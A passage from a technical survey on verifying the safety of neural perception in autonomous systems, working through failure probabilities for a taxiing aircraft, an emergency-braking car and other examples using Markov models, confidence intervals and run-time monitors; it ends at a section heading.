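The same procedure gives 0.121 for a left turn and 0.614 for going straight, which is the right action here. The aircraft therefore turns unnecessarily in 39% of first steps, although no failure is possible yet.

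After the wrong right turn, the aircraft is right of the centre line and heading right. In that position, the offset reading is "centre" with probability 0.339 and "left" with 0.001, and the heading reading is "straight" with 0.377 and "left" with 0.107. The probability of another right turn is

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.

The mirror-image sequence of two left turns is much less likely. Its second turn has a probability of about 0.00004, because none of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the reading "right". The probability of a heading failure within two steps is therefore

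0.266 × 0.0368 + 0.121 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.0098.

Nearly all of this comes from two mistaken right turns in a row. The critical cell of the heading matrix contains the 211 images in which the aircraft was heading right but the reading was "left". TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70% does not reflect how much this cell matters.

The aircraft can first leave the taxiway at the third step. By then, with the same rates, the probability is 1.7% for a heading failure and 0.9% for leaving the taxiway. From the fourth step on, the combined risk stays between about 2.3% and 2.5% per step.

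### Longer runs with a model checker

Continuing this calculation by hand for 30 steps would be impractical. Păsăreanu and colleagues gave the chain to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the exact probability that a property holds in a finite model with known transition probabilities. The user writes the states and transitions as a short text and asks for the probability that the system eventually reaches a failure state. In the published code, a constant N sets the horizon and the aircraft moves N − 1 times, so the two-step calculation above corresponds to N = 3. For N = 30, PRISM took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

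Statistical model checking samples runs of the system, whereas PRISM adds up the probabilities of all possible runs of the model. Its answer therefore has no sampling error of its own, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes no longer to calculate than one of 0.1. An engineer can also change the controller's table and recalculate at once, using the same images. But the answer is exact only for the model. If the true probability of reading a right heading as "left" were twice the measured one, the two-step heading failure would be almost twice as likely as PRISM calculated, and the output would not show the error.

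Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray also fed a confusion matrix into a model of the whole system when they studied the car at the crosswalk. Păsăreanu and colleagues added both a check that rejects doubtful images during operation and confidence intervals for the result.

### Rejecting doubtful images

A run-time guard checks every input while the system operates. The guard for TaxiNet does this using the network's internal values. In a separate set of 5,554 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues marked those on which the network was wrong by more than 1 m or more than 5°. A decision-tree algorithm then searched for rules, which are ranges of internal values that occurred only with wrong readings. The network was wrong on all 755 images that matched one of these rules. If a new image matches a selected rule, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it stops.

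Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. Among those that pass, heading accuracy rises from 70% to 76% and offset accuracy from 62.4% to 65.8%. These gains look modest, but the two-step heading failure, recalculated with the new matrices, falls by more than half:

0.237 × 0.0181 ≈ 0.0043.

The guard happens to remove many of the most dangerous errors. The share of rightward headings read as "left" falls from 10.7% to 4.8%, and this share matters far more for this controller than the average over all cells.

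Under the model, the system seldom has to stop. A picture fails the check with probability 0.179, so ten in a row fail with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per control step. This assumes that each picture's result is independent of the others. If the guard rejects a picture because of glare, the next one, taken a moment later from the same place, will probably show the same glare. In the extreme case where all ten pictures pass or fail together, the aircraft stops in 17.9% of steps. The true rate must lie between these two figures, and the matrix can't be used to narrow the range.

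### Confidence intervals for the result

The rates in the matrices are estimated from finite samples, so the failure probability calculated from them is also uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to quantify this uncertainty. FACT first derives a formula for the failure probability, with a symbol for each uncertain rate. It then calculates confidence intervals for the rates from the image counts, and searches for the smallest and largest values the formula can take when the rates stay within those intervals.

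The main sequence in the two-step example shows the principle. Its probability is the product of four rates:

0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.0093.

If each rate gets a 98.75% interval, we can be at least 95% confident that all four intervals contain the true rates. The interval for the last rate, which comes from 211 images out of 1,972, is 0.090 to 0.124, and the other three intervals are narrower relative to their rates. Multiplying the four lower ends gives about 0.007, and multiplying the four upper ends gives about 0.012. This range is conservative because all four rates are unlikely to be at their extremes at once.

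This approach soon becomes too slow for the full model. With a limit of two hours, FACT produced no intervals beyond N = 4, which is three control steps. Within that horizon, the guarded system had lower failure probabilities and tighter intervals than the unguarded one. The intervals for the probability of stopping after ten rejections did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that FACT's optimiser has numerical trouble with such small probabilities. They mention a newer tool that should scale better but was not yet mature enough for their models.

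Even to reach N = 4, they had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. So although PRISM can calculate a failure probability for a taxiing run of realistic length, the intervals cover only the start of the run and rest on the assumption that unobserved errors are impossible.

### A separate model for each lighting condition

A single confusion matrix combines results from all the conditions in which the pictures were taken. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and reports heading accuracy of 91.25% on the bright set and 53.87% on the dark set. An overall accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of the images were bright. The kinds of error also differed. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network gave the correct pair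 of readings for 964 bright images and "centred, heading left" for 44. For dark images, it gave the correct pair 499 times and "centred, heading left" 621 times.

Watson and colleagues therefore built one Markov chain for each condition and joined them in sequence. Each block consists of 20 control steps in constant light, and they summarise it by two objects:

- A is a table that gives, for each starting state and each final state, the probability of ending there without a failure.
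- b is a list that gives, for each starting state, the probability of a failure during the block.

If block 1 comes before block 2, the summary of the pair is

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second formula adds the probability that the system fails in the first block to the probability that it survives that block and fails later, summed over the states in which the first block can end. Watson and colleagues illustrate the summaries with a system that has two states. In one block, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. If it starts in state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. Over two blocks, a system that starts in state 1 therefore fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

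PRISM has to compute each block's summary only once. Computing all the summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds, and engineers can then combine them into sequences of any length by multiplying matrices. A direct PRISM calculation for 64 bright blocks took 482 seconds.

The next table gives the probability of either failure over two blocks (40 steps). In the middle column, the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight. In the last column, it has at least a 90% probability of starting in any bin except the two outermost. The rest of the starting probability may fall anywhere, and each figure is for the distribution that makes failure most likely.

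| Lighting | Mostly centred and straight | Mostly away from the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Redrawn at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The 10% of starts that are unfavourable have a large effect on the small failure probabilities. In bright light, an aircraft fails with probability 0.009 if it starts centred and straight, and 0.221 if it starts on the far right and heading right. The first entry in the table is 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030, so nearly three quarters of it comes from the unfavourable starts.

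In the dark, an aircraft heading straight is safer starting on the far left than in the centre. Its probability of failure over one block of 20 steps is 0.265 from the far left and 0.301 from the centre. The many false "heading left" readings make the controller turn right, so an aircraft on the left has more room before it leaves the taxiway. An aircraft that starts on the far right, heading right, fails with probability 0.829.

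The bottom row corresponds to the original approach with a single pooled matrix, which in effect redraws the lighting at random for each picture. Its failure probability of 0.307 is close to the weighted average of the all-bright and all-dark results (0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551 = 0.33), but it describes neither a day flight nor a night flight. It also depends on the mix of lighting in the test images. If an airport used the system in bright light 90% of the time, the expected failure probability would be about 0.9 × 0.030 + 0.1 × 0.551 = 0.08.

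Watson and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner, where the conditions are left turns, right turns and straight sections. Starting mostly centred and straight, the car failed with probability 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. The probability rose to 0.514 on a track with a right turn, two straights and only one left turn, probably because of the position in which the car entered the left turn. Tests of each segment from its ideal starting point would not reveal this.

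### When nobody knows the order of conditions

Clouds do not follow a timetable, so an engineer may be unable to say which lighting comes when. This is a choice without probabilities, which plain sampling cannot handle. Watson and colleagues bound the failure probability over every possible order with a rule that needs two facts about each condition:

1. If the probabilities of the starting states satisfy some requirement φ, the block fails with probability at most ε.
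2. The probabilities of the final states, given no failure, satisfy φ again.

If both hold for every condition, then k blocks in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The second fact allows the argument to repeat, because the survivors of each block are an acceptable start for the next.

In the two-state example, let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. From the worst starting distribution that satisfies φ, the probability of failure in one block is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is slightly too low. The distribution over states among the surviving runs again satisfies φ, so the rule can be applied to the next block. For two blocks, it gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.83² = 0.311, and the exact value from the same start is 0.301.

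For TaxiNet, the rule worked with ε = 0.306 when each block could be bright or dark. The bound is 0.52 for two blocks, 0.84 for five and 0.97 for ten. The bound rises this fast because an adversary could choose darkness every time. If all blocks are bright, ε = 0.01 works and the bound for ten blocks is 0.096. On the racing car, ε was 0.74 for tracks of any shape and 0.13 for tracks without left turns. A value of 0.74 is useless as a guarantee, but the designer can see from the comparison that left turns need fixing. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the high error figures, because they come from coarse models of the real systems.

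### How well the images represent operation

The calculation assumes that the images for each state are independent draws from the distribution of images the camera will capture in use. *Case Study*, by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, gives reason to doubt the independence. They analysed a Boeing network with the same task, input size and number of layers, using images that the flight simulator X-Plane generated at regular intervals as the aircraft moved. They used 13,885 images to find rules and 2,777 to test them, 16,662 in all. The 5,554 and 11,108 images in the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues add up to the same total, so both teams probably used the same collection.

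Successive frames of a taxiing run are nearly identical. Kadron and colleagues found that the images matching one rule for wrong offsets included 24 unbroken sequences, and those matching one rule for wrong headings included 30. These sequences averaged at most about 17 and 19 frames, respectively. If 18 such frames count as one independent image, the 1,972 images with a right heading count as about 110, and the 95% interval for the critical 10.7% widens from about ±1.4 percentage points to about ±5.8. Similarity between frames may also affect the evaluation of the guard. If neighbouring frames were split between the images used to derive the rules and those used to test them, the two sets closely resembled each other and the improvement in accuracy is overstated.

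A later taxiing study, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), avoided some of this. It placed a small robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway and saved 5,500 pictures. Random placement makes the positions independent, although all the pictures still come from one simulated world.

Dividing the images by brightness removes one source of error, but skid marks, rain and worn paint can also hide the line, and each would need its own images for every state. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* points out that earlier work of this kind did not examine what happens when visual conditions differ from those used to build the model. To address this, Peper and colleagues use interval Markov models, in which each transition probability is a range instead of a single number.

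### Errors that persist or occur together

Multiplying the probabilities for the two steps assumes that, given the aircraft's state, a wrong reading at one step does not make a wrong reading at the next more likely. The recorded sequences in Kadron and colleagues' data suggest that it does. One run of offset errors above 1 m lasted for 34 consecutive frames, and one run of heading errors above 5° lasted for 65. Even if the network were wrong on four frames in five, the probability of 65 independent errors in a row would be only about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

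Dependence between the errors can raise the probability of the two-step heading failure from 0.0098 to at most about 0.037. When the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, a second wrong right turn occurs in 3.7% of cases, and the failure is most likely if the conditions that cause this error always cause the first wrong turn as well. If the two errors never occur under the same conditions, the probability is almost zero. As with the pedestrian whom a detector misses in all ten frames, the error rates alone are not enough to determine which case applies. Separate models for bright and dark conditions account for the dependence caused by lighting, but within each model the errors are still independent from step to step.

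The network also estimates offset and heading from the same picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they treat the two as independent for simplicity, and that a matrix for pairs of readings would be more precise. Continuing the hand calculation to 40 steps with their published rates gives a probability of about 0.59 for either failure. Watson and colleagues, who counted readings in pairs, obtained at most 0.31 for the same start with their pooled model. If the controller, the aircraft model and the images are the same in both studies, as they appear to be, using separate matrices nearly doubles the estimate. The error is on the safe side here, but it might not be for another network.

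### Coarse states

One state covers 3.2 m of taxiway and 23° of heading, and the model assumes that the network's error rates are the same everywhere in it. Watson and colleagues state this assumption and leave finer models to later work. An aircraft that drifts into a state from the left will be near the state's left edge, where the reading "left" is more likely than it is on average across the state.

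The bins also limit which requirements the model can express. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. The central bin extends to 1.6 m, so a model with these bins cannot distinguish an aircraft that meets the requirement from one that narrowly violates it.

A three-action controller is also cruder than those engineers use. The aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has a similar network but a conventional PID controller, which adjusts the steering according to the size of the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. With such a controller, a small misreading leads to a small correction. In the Markov chain, a reading of 11.6° counts as straight, while 11.7° can set off a turn that moves the aircraft by a whole bin,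 so the model probably exaggerates the harm from small errors. It also does not represent speed or time, so a failure probability of 2.3% per step cannot be converted into a rate per hour or per kilometre.

### Errors that never occurred in the test

A cell with a count of zero gives a transition probability of zero. In the matrix from Păsăreanu and colleagues, four of the 2,693 images from just left of the centre produced a reading of "right", and four of the 3,304 from just right of it produced "left". Only the outermost bins have no such errors. The paper nevertheless remarks that the network makes no blatant errors, such as mistaking the left side of the line for the right, and suggests that formal proofs could rule such errors out.

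Those bins have the fewest images. With no error in 398 independent images from the far left, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is 0.75%. According to the matrices, an aircraft on the far left and heading straight turns left and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.008 per step. If the probability of the reading "right" or "far right" were 0.75%, the probability of leaving the taxiway would be 0.013 per step, more than 50% higher.

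The unobserved transitions matter less for heading failures over two steps. In the one case where FACT could finish with them included, the intervals were almost the same as without them, and the calculation took 141 seconds instead of 6. The hand calculation also shows a small effect. With no error in 2,101 images, the rate at which a left heading is read as "right" could be as high as 0.14%, which would add only about 0.0001 to the total of 0.0098.

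Zero error counts in the component tests matter most when the derived failure probability is also zero. Watson and colleagues derive a failure probability of exactly 0 for the racing car over any number of straight sections. They tested its network on 1,000 simulated observations for each state in each type of section, so an error that never appeared in a given state could still occur there about three times in a thousand. Such an error would probably occur at some point over thousands of sections.

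## Whether composed estimates match the whole system and hold in new conditions

Engineers can run the whole system and count failures to check a failure probability calculated from component tests. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated car that brakes automatically for an obstacle, in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They measured the errors of the car's obstacle detector, used them to calculate bounds on the crash probability, and compared the bounds with the crash rate in a separate set of drives.

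### The emergency-braking test

The car drives towards a stationary red Toyota Prius in CARLA, a driving simulator. At each time step, a YOLO11 object-detection network classifies the camera image as containing an obstacle or not. If the network detects an obstacle, the controller uses the distance and speed to choose between no, light and full braking. Otherwise, the car does not brake in that step. A run fails if the car comes within 5 m of the obstacle.

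To collect the component data, the car approached the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m. This produced 181,000 frames, each recorded with the true distance and the network's output. In the whole-system test, the car started 50 m away at 20 m/s with automatic braking switched on. It crashed in 330 of 500 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the crash probability.

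The test is hard because stopping from 20 m/s within 45 m takes an average deceleration of 4.4 m/s², and the car loses braking time with every missed frame. The high crash rate makes the comparison practical. If the crash probability were one in 10,000, 500 runs would have a 95% chance of containing no crash, and that result would be consistent with almost any low prediction.

### From frames to an interval Markov model

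Cleaveland and colleagues calculate their bounds in four steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count the detections in each.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. For confidence 1 − α in all m intervals together, use 1 − α/m for each.
3. Fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function of distance, to all the frames. Find how much the curve changes across each bin, and extend the bin's interval by that amount at both ends.
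4. Combine the intervals with a model of the controller and the car, and use the model checker PRISM to find the lowest and highest possible probabilities of a crash.

The combined model is an interval Markov model, so PRISM works with ranges of transition probabilities. Suppose a car crashes only if it misses the obstacle in three successive bins, and the detection rate in each bin is between 0.4 and 0.6. The crash probability is then between 0.4³ = 0.064 and 0.6³ = 0.216, while a single estimate of 0.5 per bin would give 0.125. The lowest detection rate is always the worst here. If the requirement also forbids needless stops, a low detection rate can be the worst in one state and a high rate the worst in another, so the model checker has to search for the worst combination.

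The model also contains choices without probabilities. A car in a 1 m stretch of road may reach either of two stretches at the next step, depending on its exact starting position. PRISM analyses both possibilities, so the model gives a range of crash probabilities even when its detection rates are exact.

The third step is necessary because the binomial interval covers only the average detection rate in a bin, and the rate may be lower at the bin's far edge. To study this effect, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the network with a random-number generator whose detection rate follows a known logistic curve, with rates of 18% at 50 m, 50% at 35 m and 95% at 5 m. The rate rises from 38% to 62% as the car moves from 40 m to 30 m. The interval for a 10 m bin there must be extended by 24 percentage points at both ends, because the average could in principle lie near either extreme.

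Narrow bins need less extension but contain fewer frames. The next table combines the steepest part of this curve with the CARLA data's frame density, about 862 per metre, at an overall confidence of 95%.

| Bin width | Frames per bin | Binomial margin (percentage points) | Extension (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 431 | ±9.2 | ±1.2 |
| 1 m | 862 | ±6.3 | ±2.5 |
| 5 m | 4,310 | ±2.5 | ±12.4 |
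| 10 m | 8,619 | ±1.6 | ±24.5 |

With these numbers, the total is smallest at a width of about 1 m. More frames would make narrower bins worthwhile.

### Four predictions against the observed crash rate

In the CARLA test, the bounds from the full method contained the whole interval for the observed rate at every bin width. Without the third step, they did so only for narrow bins. Cleaveland and colleagues also modelled the detector with the logistic curve and its confidence interval, but this failed for narrow bins. A model that used the observed detection rate in each bin, without an interval, never contained the observed result.

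That last detector model, which Cleaveland and colleagues tested, comes from a 2023 paper by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, who studied the car at the crosswalk. Its confusion matrix varies with distance. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), by the same three researchers, introduced their method of building a Markov chain from a confusion matrix and a controller.

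The comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier method is meant to produce an estimate, not a bound. An estimate is enough for many design decisions, such as whether a detector with higher recall and lower precision would make the car meet its requirement more often. However, the CARLA result shows that such an estimate does not prove that the failure probability is below a limit.

Sampling error alone probably does not explain why the estimates missed. With 862 frames in a 1 m bin, the standard error of the detection rate is at most 1.7 percentage points, and errors in different bins partly cancel over an approach. Differences between the model and the drives could matter more. The frames came from a car moving at a steady 6 m/s, while the crashes came from a car braking from 20 m/s, and errors in successive frames may be related. If these differences caused the misses, the full method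 succeeded partly because its intervals were wide enough to cover errors they were not designed for.

Wide bounds also pass this kind of test easily, since a range from 0 to 1 would contain any result. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are quite conservative for wide bins in the random-number generator experiment. In that experiment, 70% of the calculated extension was still enough to contain the observed rate.

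### What the theorem assumes about a bin

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − α, the true probability of a safe run lies between the model's lowest and highest values. The proof assumes that the logistic curve changes across each bin by at least as much as the true detection rate does. They report that this assumption largely held in their experiments and leave a theoretical analysis to later work.

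A logistic curve in one variable only rises or only falls, so it cannot represent a local dip. Suppose a reflection covers the Prius's rear window between 22 m and 23 m, and the detector's rate falls from 80% to 20% there before recovering. The fitted curve might change by only 10 percentage points across the 5 m bin that contains the dip. The extended interval could exclude the true rate at 22.5 m, however high the confidence level. An engineer can look for such dips by splitting each bin and comparing the detection rates in its parts.

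The binomial intervals also assume that the frames in a bin are independent. Each approach at 6 m/s produced about 362 frames, or one every 0.58 m, so a 5 m bin contains eight or nine consecutive frames from every run. If the frames from the same run always gave the same output within a bin, the 4,310 frames would be equivalent to 500 independent ones, and the margin would grow from ±2.5 to ±7.2 percentage points. Bins narrower than 0.58 m avoid this problem because each run contributes at most one frame to a bin. Frames in neighbouring bins would still resemble each other, but dividing α by the number of bins is valid under any dependence between bins.

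Given the car's state, the model treats each detection during a drive as a new random draw, as the TaxiNet models do. The CARLA test is a poor check of this assumption because its crash rate is high. Suppose a car gets 20 frames, detects the obstacle in half of them on average, and needs at least 11 detections to stop. It crashes with probability 0.59 if the detections are independent and 0.50 if all 20 frames in a run have the same result. If it needs only five detections, the probability is 0.006 with independent detections and still 0.50 with identical results. The test therefore supports the method when crashes are frequent, but a model that agreed with the test could still be badly wrong about a safer car.

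### Using the model in a new environment

Distribution shift can also make a component test outdated. In snow, or with a black van in place of the red Prius, the YOLO11 network would have different detection rates, and the change would not show up in the original 181,000 frames.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a step that measures whether an existing interval model still fits. Peper and colleagues first divide the states into small tiles, place the system in each one, and record the position estimates from its perception. They compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile and combine these intervals with the known controller and dynamics. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success, 1 − β, that the model allows. In the original environment, the system therefore succeeds with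 probability at least 1 − β, with confidence 1 − α over the training data.

For a new environment, they collect fresh data and update a belief about the probabilities in each tile. The belief starts as a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which makes every combination of probabilities equally plausible. Each new observation adds 1 to the parameter for the estimate that occurred. They then draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculate the share that lies entirely within the model's intervals.

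Suppose a tile has only two possible readings, right and wrong, and the model's interval for the probability of a right reading is 0.85 to 0.95.

| Readings in the new environment | Probability that the true rate is within the interval |
|---|---|
| 90 right out of 100 | 0.89 |
| 80 right out of 100 | 0.07 |
| 9 right out of 10 | 0.41 |

A low value can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there is too little data. The starting belief also has a noticeable effect in small samples. In an example from the paper, a tile has 28 observations spread over four of 11 possible estimates. After the update, the seven estimates that never occurred still have a combined probability of 18%.

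If γ is the probability, given the new data and the starting belief, that the new environment lies outside the model, Peper and colleagues conclude with confidence 1 − γ that the system succeeds there with probability at least 1 − β. This guarantee has the same nested form as the original, but 1 − γ is a probability about this particular environment, whereas 1 − α is a success rate over repeated studies.

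### How the nested guarantee performed

In Peper and colleagues' first case study, a simulated agent moves from one corner of a 12 × 12 area towards a waypoint at (10, 10). It knows its own position but must estimate the waypoint's. It succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates recorded in each, and took about two minutes to build. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the starting corner and 0.84 from a point much nearer the waypoint.

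In four sets of 1,000 runs in the original environment, the agent always succeeded, so the guarantee of 0.69 is true but far below the real rate. This is partly because the model allows many movements that the agent never makes. The model covered every observed trajectory, but only about a fifth of the transitions found in either the model or the real system occurred in both.

Peper and colleagues then shifted the agent's estimate of the waypoint. The median fit over all tiles was 0.65 to 0.78 in the original environment and 0.00 in all ten shifted ones, where the agent's success rate ranged from 50.5% down to 2.5%. This separates the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. Even the smallest, at 2.45 units, was more than the radius within which the agent counts as successful. The researchers left out smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need the method, because the success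 rates could still have been consistent with the model.

The second case study uses a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy pictures, and another network chooses the direction of the engine's push. The model had 1,008 tiles with 100 pictures each. For two starting states, the guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991. In both states, the car is already near the top and moving at or close to its maximum speed, so it needs only a few steps. The result therefore provides little evidence about a complete climb from the valley.

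In both studies, choosing α involved a trade-off. A smaller α gives wider intervals, which are more likely to contain a new environment's probabilities but also allow the model checker to use worse ones, lowering the guaranteed success probability. Tile size had a larger effect. Reducing the tiles from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised the guarantee for the waypoint task from 0.067 to 0.695.

Several steps between the theorem and these numbers are weak:

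- As printed, the algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. If each tile's intervals had exactly 95% confidence, about 29 of the 576 tiles would contain at least one wrong interval.
- The algorithm computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in the data. An estimate absent from 200 observations could still have a probability of 1.5%.
- The guarantee for a new environment requires every tile to fit at once, but the experiments report the median tile. If 576 tiles each fit with probability 0.7, independently, the probability that all of them fit is about 10⁻⁸⁹.

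Peper and colleagues describe the lowest value over all tiles as a conservative summary. Even that is too high as an estimate of the probability that all tiles fit, which can never exceed the probability for the worst tile. They chose the median because tiles with few observations give very low values. The median works well as a warning that something has changed, but it cannot serve as the 1 − γ in the guarantee. However, requiring a fit in every tile is stricter than necessary for safety, since the agent rarely visits many of them. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating on the states that matter most for the result.

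Sampling intervals also work poorly as a tolerance for change because they narrow as data accumulates. If a reading is right 90% of the time, 200 observations give a margin of about ±4 percentage points, and 20,000 give about ±0.4. A new environment with a rate of 88% would probably fall within the first model's interval but outside the second's, although the second model describes the original environment better. An engineer who wants a model that survives small changes could instead widen the intervals deliberately, as long as the model checker still returns an acceptable failure probability.

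### Combining checks on several assumptions

Collecting a new dataset before each use is often impractical, because conditions can change during a single trip. Run-time monitoring instead checks, while the system operates, whether the assumptions behind the guarantee still hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a separate monitor for each assumption and a logical formula that combines them.

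Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using sonar and three learned components. An earlier formal analysis had shown that the vehicle meets its requirements under six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in one of the states for which the analysis succeeded.
- A2: it moves as the model predicts, within an error limit.
- A3: the estimated distance to an obstacle is accurate, within a limit.
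- A4: the estimated distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate, within limits.
- A5: the detector does not miss obstacles.
- A6: the detector does not report obstacles that are not there.

Requiring all six at every moment would be needlessly strict. If the detector currently reports an obstacle, it has not missed one, so A5 is irrelevant. If it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. The condition for the guarantee is therefore

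(no detection and A1, A2, A4, A5) or (detection and A1, A2, A3, A4, A6).

The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the explanation in its text.

Each monitor outputs a probability that its assumption holds, for example from a filter that compares the vehicle's movements with the model. Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and Ruchkin and colleagues expect those about the same component to be correlated. For example, murky water can make the detector both miss an obstacle and misjudge the distance to the next one. If four assumptions each hold with probability 0.95, the probability that all four hold is 0.81 if they are independent, but can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95 if their dependence is unknown. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the four 5% risks. It is valid however the assumptions are related,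 but soon becomes too low to be useful as the number of assumptions grows.

The combined value is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe if the individual probabilities are accurate. Some violations are harmless, such as when a strong current pushes the vehicle outside the modelled limits while it is far from both the pipeline and any obstacle. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore want the formula to exclude violations that do not matter at the moment, so that the vehicle does not abandon many missions unnecessarily.

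### Why repeated looks need a different test

A monitor checks the data again after every step, but an ordinary significance test controls the false alarm rate for only a single test. Suppose an engineer tests at the 5% level whether a network's average error has increased. If nothing has changed, one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing the growing dataset at ten equally spaced times raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and testing it a hundred times raises it to about 37%. The chance approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

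An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the engineer checks the results and whenever they decide to stop. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply one to the barrier certificates described earlier in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. In their version, the certificate's value, B, must not increase on average from one step to the next. If this condition holds, a system that starts at state x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). When engineers learn B from data, the condition may fail in places the data did not cover, or after the environment changes.

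The test works like a series of bets against the certificate:

1. Start with a capital of M = 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake λ from past data only, between 0 and 1/B, where B is the current value.
3. After the step, multiply M by 1 + λ × (the change in B).
4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 1/α.

With λ = 5, a rise of 0.02 in B multiplies the capital by 1.1 and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so no choice of stakes makes the expected capital grow. The limit on λ prevents the capital from becoming negative. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. For α = 0.05, this threshold is 20. Wald's sequential test relies on the same principle, since its likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 when p equals p₀.

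The guarantee holds for any betting rule, but the speed of detection depends on the rule. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when B has recently been rising and set it to zero when B has been falling. They compare this with a fixed rule, λ = 1/B, under which the capital equals the current value of B divided by its starting value.

They tested the adaptive and fixed rules on small simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. For one valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% with the adaptive rule and 4.8% with the fixed rule, both within the 5% limit. They then added an unmodelled push, starting at step 100, to an oscillating system whose certificate had been valid. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states with the adaptive rule and 18% with the fixed rule. For a neural-network controller whose learned certificate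 was wrong from the start, it exceeded 5% for 79% of starting states with the adaptive rule and 24% with the fixed rule.

The alarm threshold can also vary over time. A threshold that starts high and falls to 1/α keeps brief disturbances early in a run from triggering alarms, and the false-alarm limit stays at α. One that starts low detects problems sooner but raises the limit above α. With the low-starting threshold that Cao and colleagues used, α = 0.05 and 400 steps, the limit is 13.6% instead of 5%.

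### Stopping at the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safe in response. Cao and colleagues measured how often runs became unsafe when they continued after the alarm and when they stopped at it. Besides the two systems with invalid certificates, they tested a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm performed three household tasks under six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force, in 180 runs. Leaving a defined workspace counted as unsafe.

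| System | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without stopping | Unsafe with a stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with an added push | 47.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural-network controller | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76.1% | 46.1% | 10.6% |

The first row shows that an alarm does not predict an accident, since the oscillator stayed inside its safe region in every run even though the certificate was no longer valid. For the robot arm, stopping prevented 64 of the 83 unsafe runs. In one of them, the alarm came at step 154, and without a stop the arm left the workspace at step 206. No fault-free run raised an alarm, although the low-starting threshold in this experiment allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 27%. The calculations added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

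The choice of threshold had a large effect. Despite the stop, 22.2% of the faulty runs were unsafe with a constant threshold and 36.1% with one that started high. The arm completed only about 6% of the tasks with or without the monitor. After Cao and colleagues used the collected runs to correct the arm's commands, it completed 56.1% of the tasks and left the workspace in 0.6%. They measured this with the same faults and starting states as before, so the improvement could be smaller in other conditions.

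### Failures that a monitor does not catch

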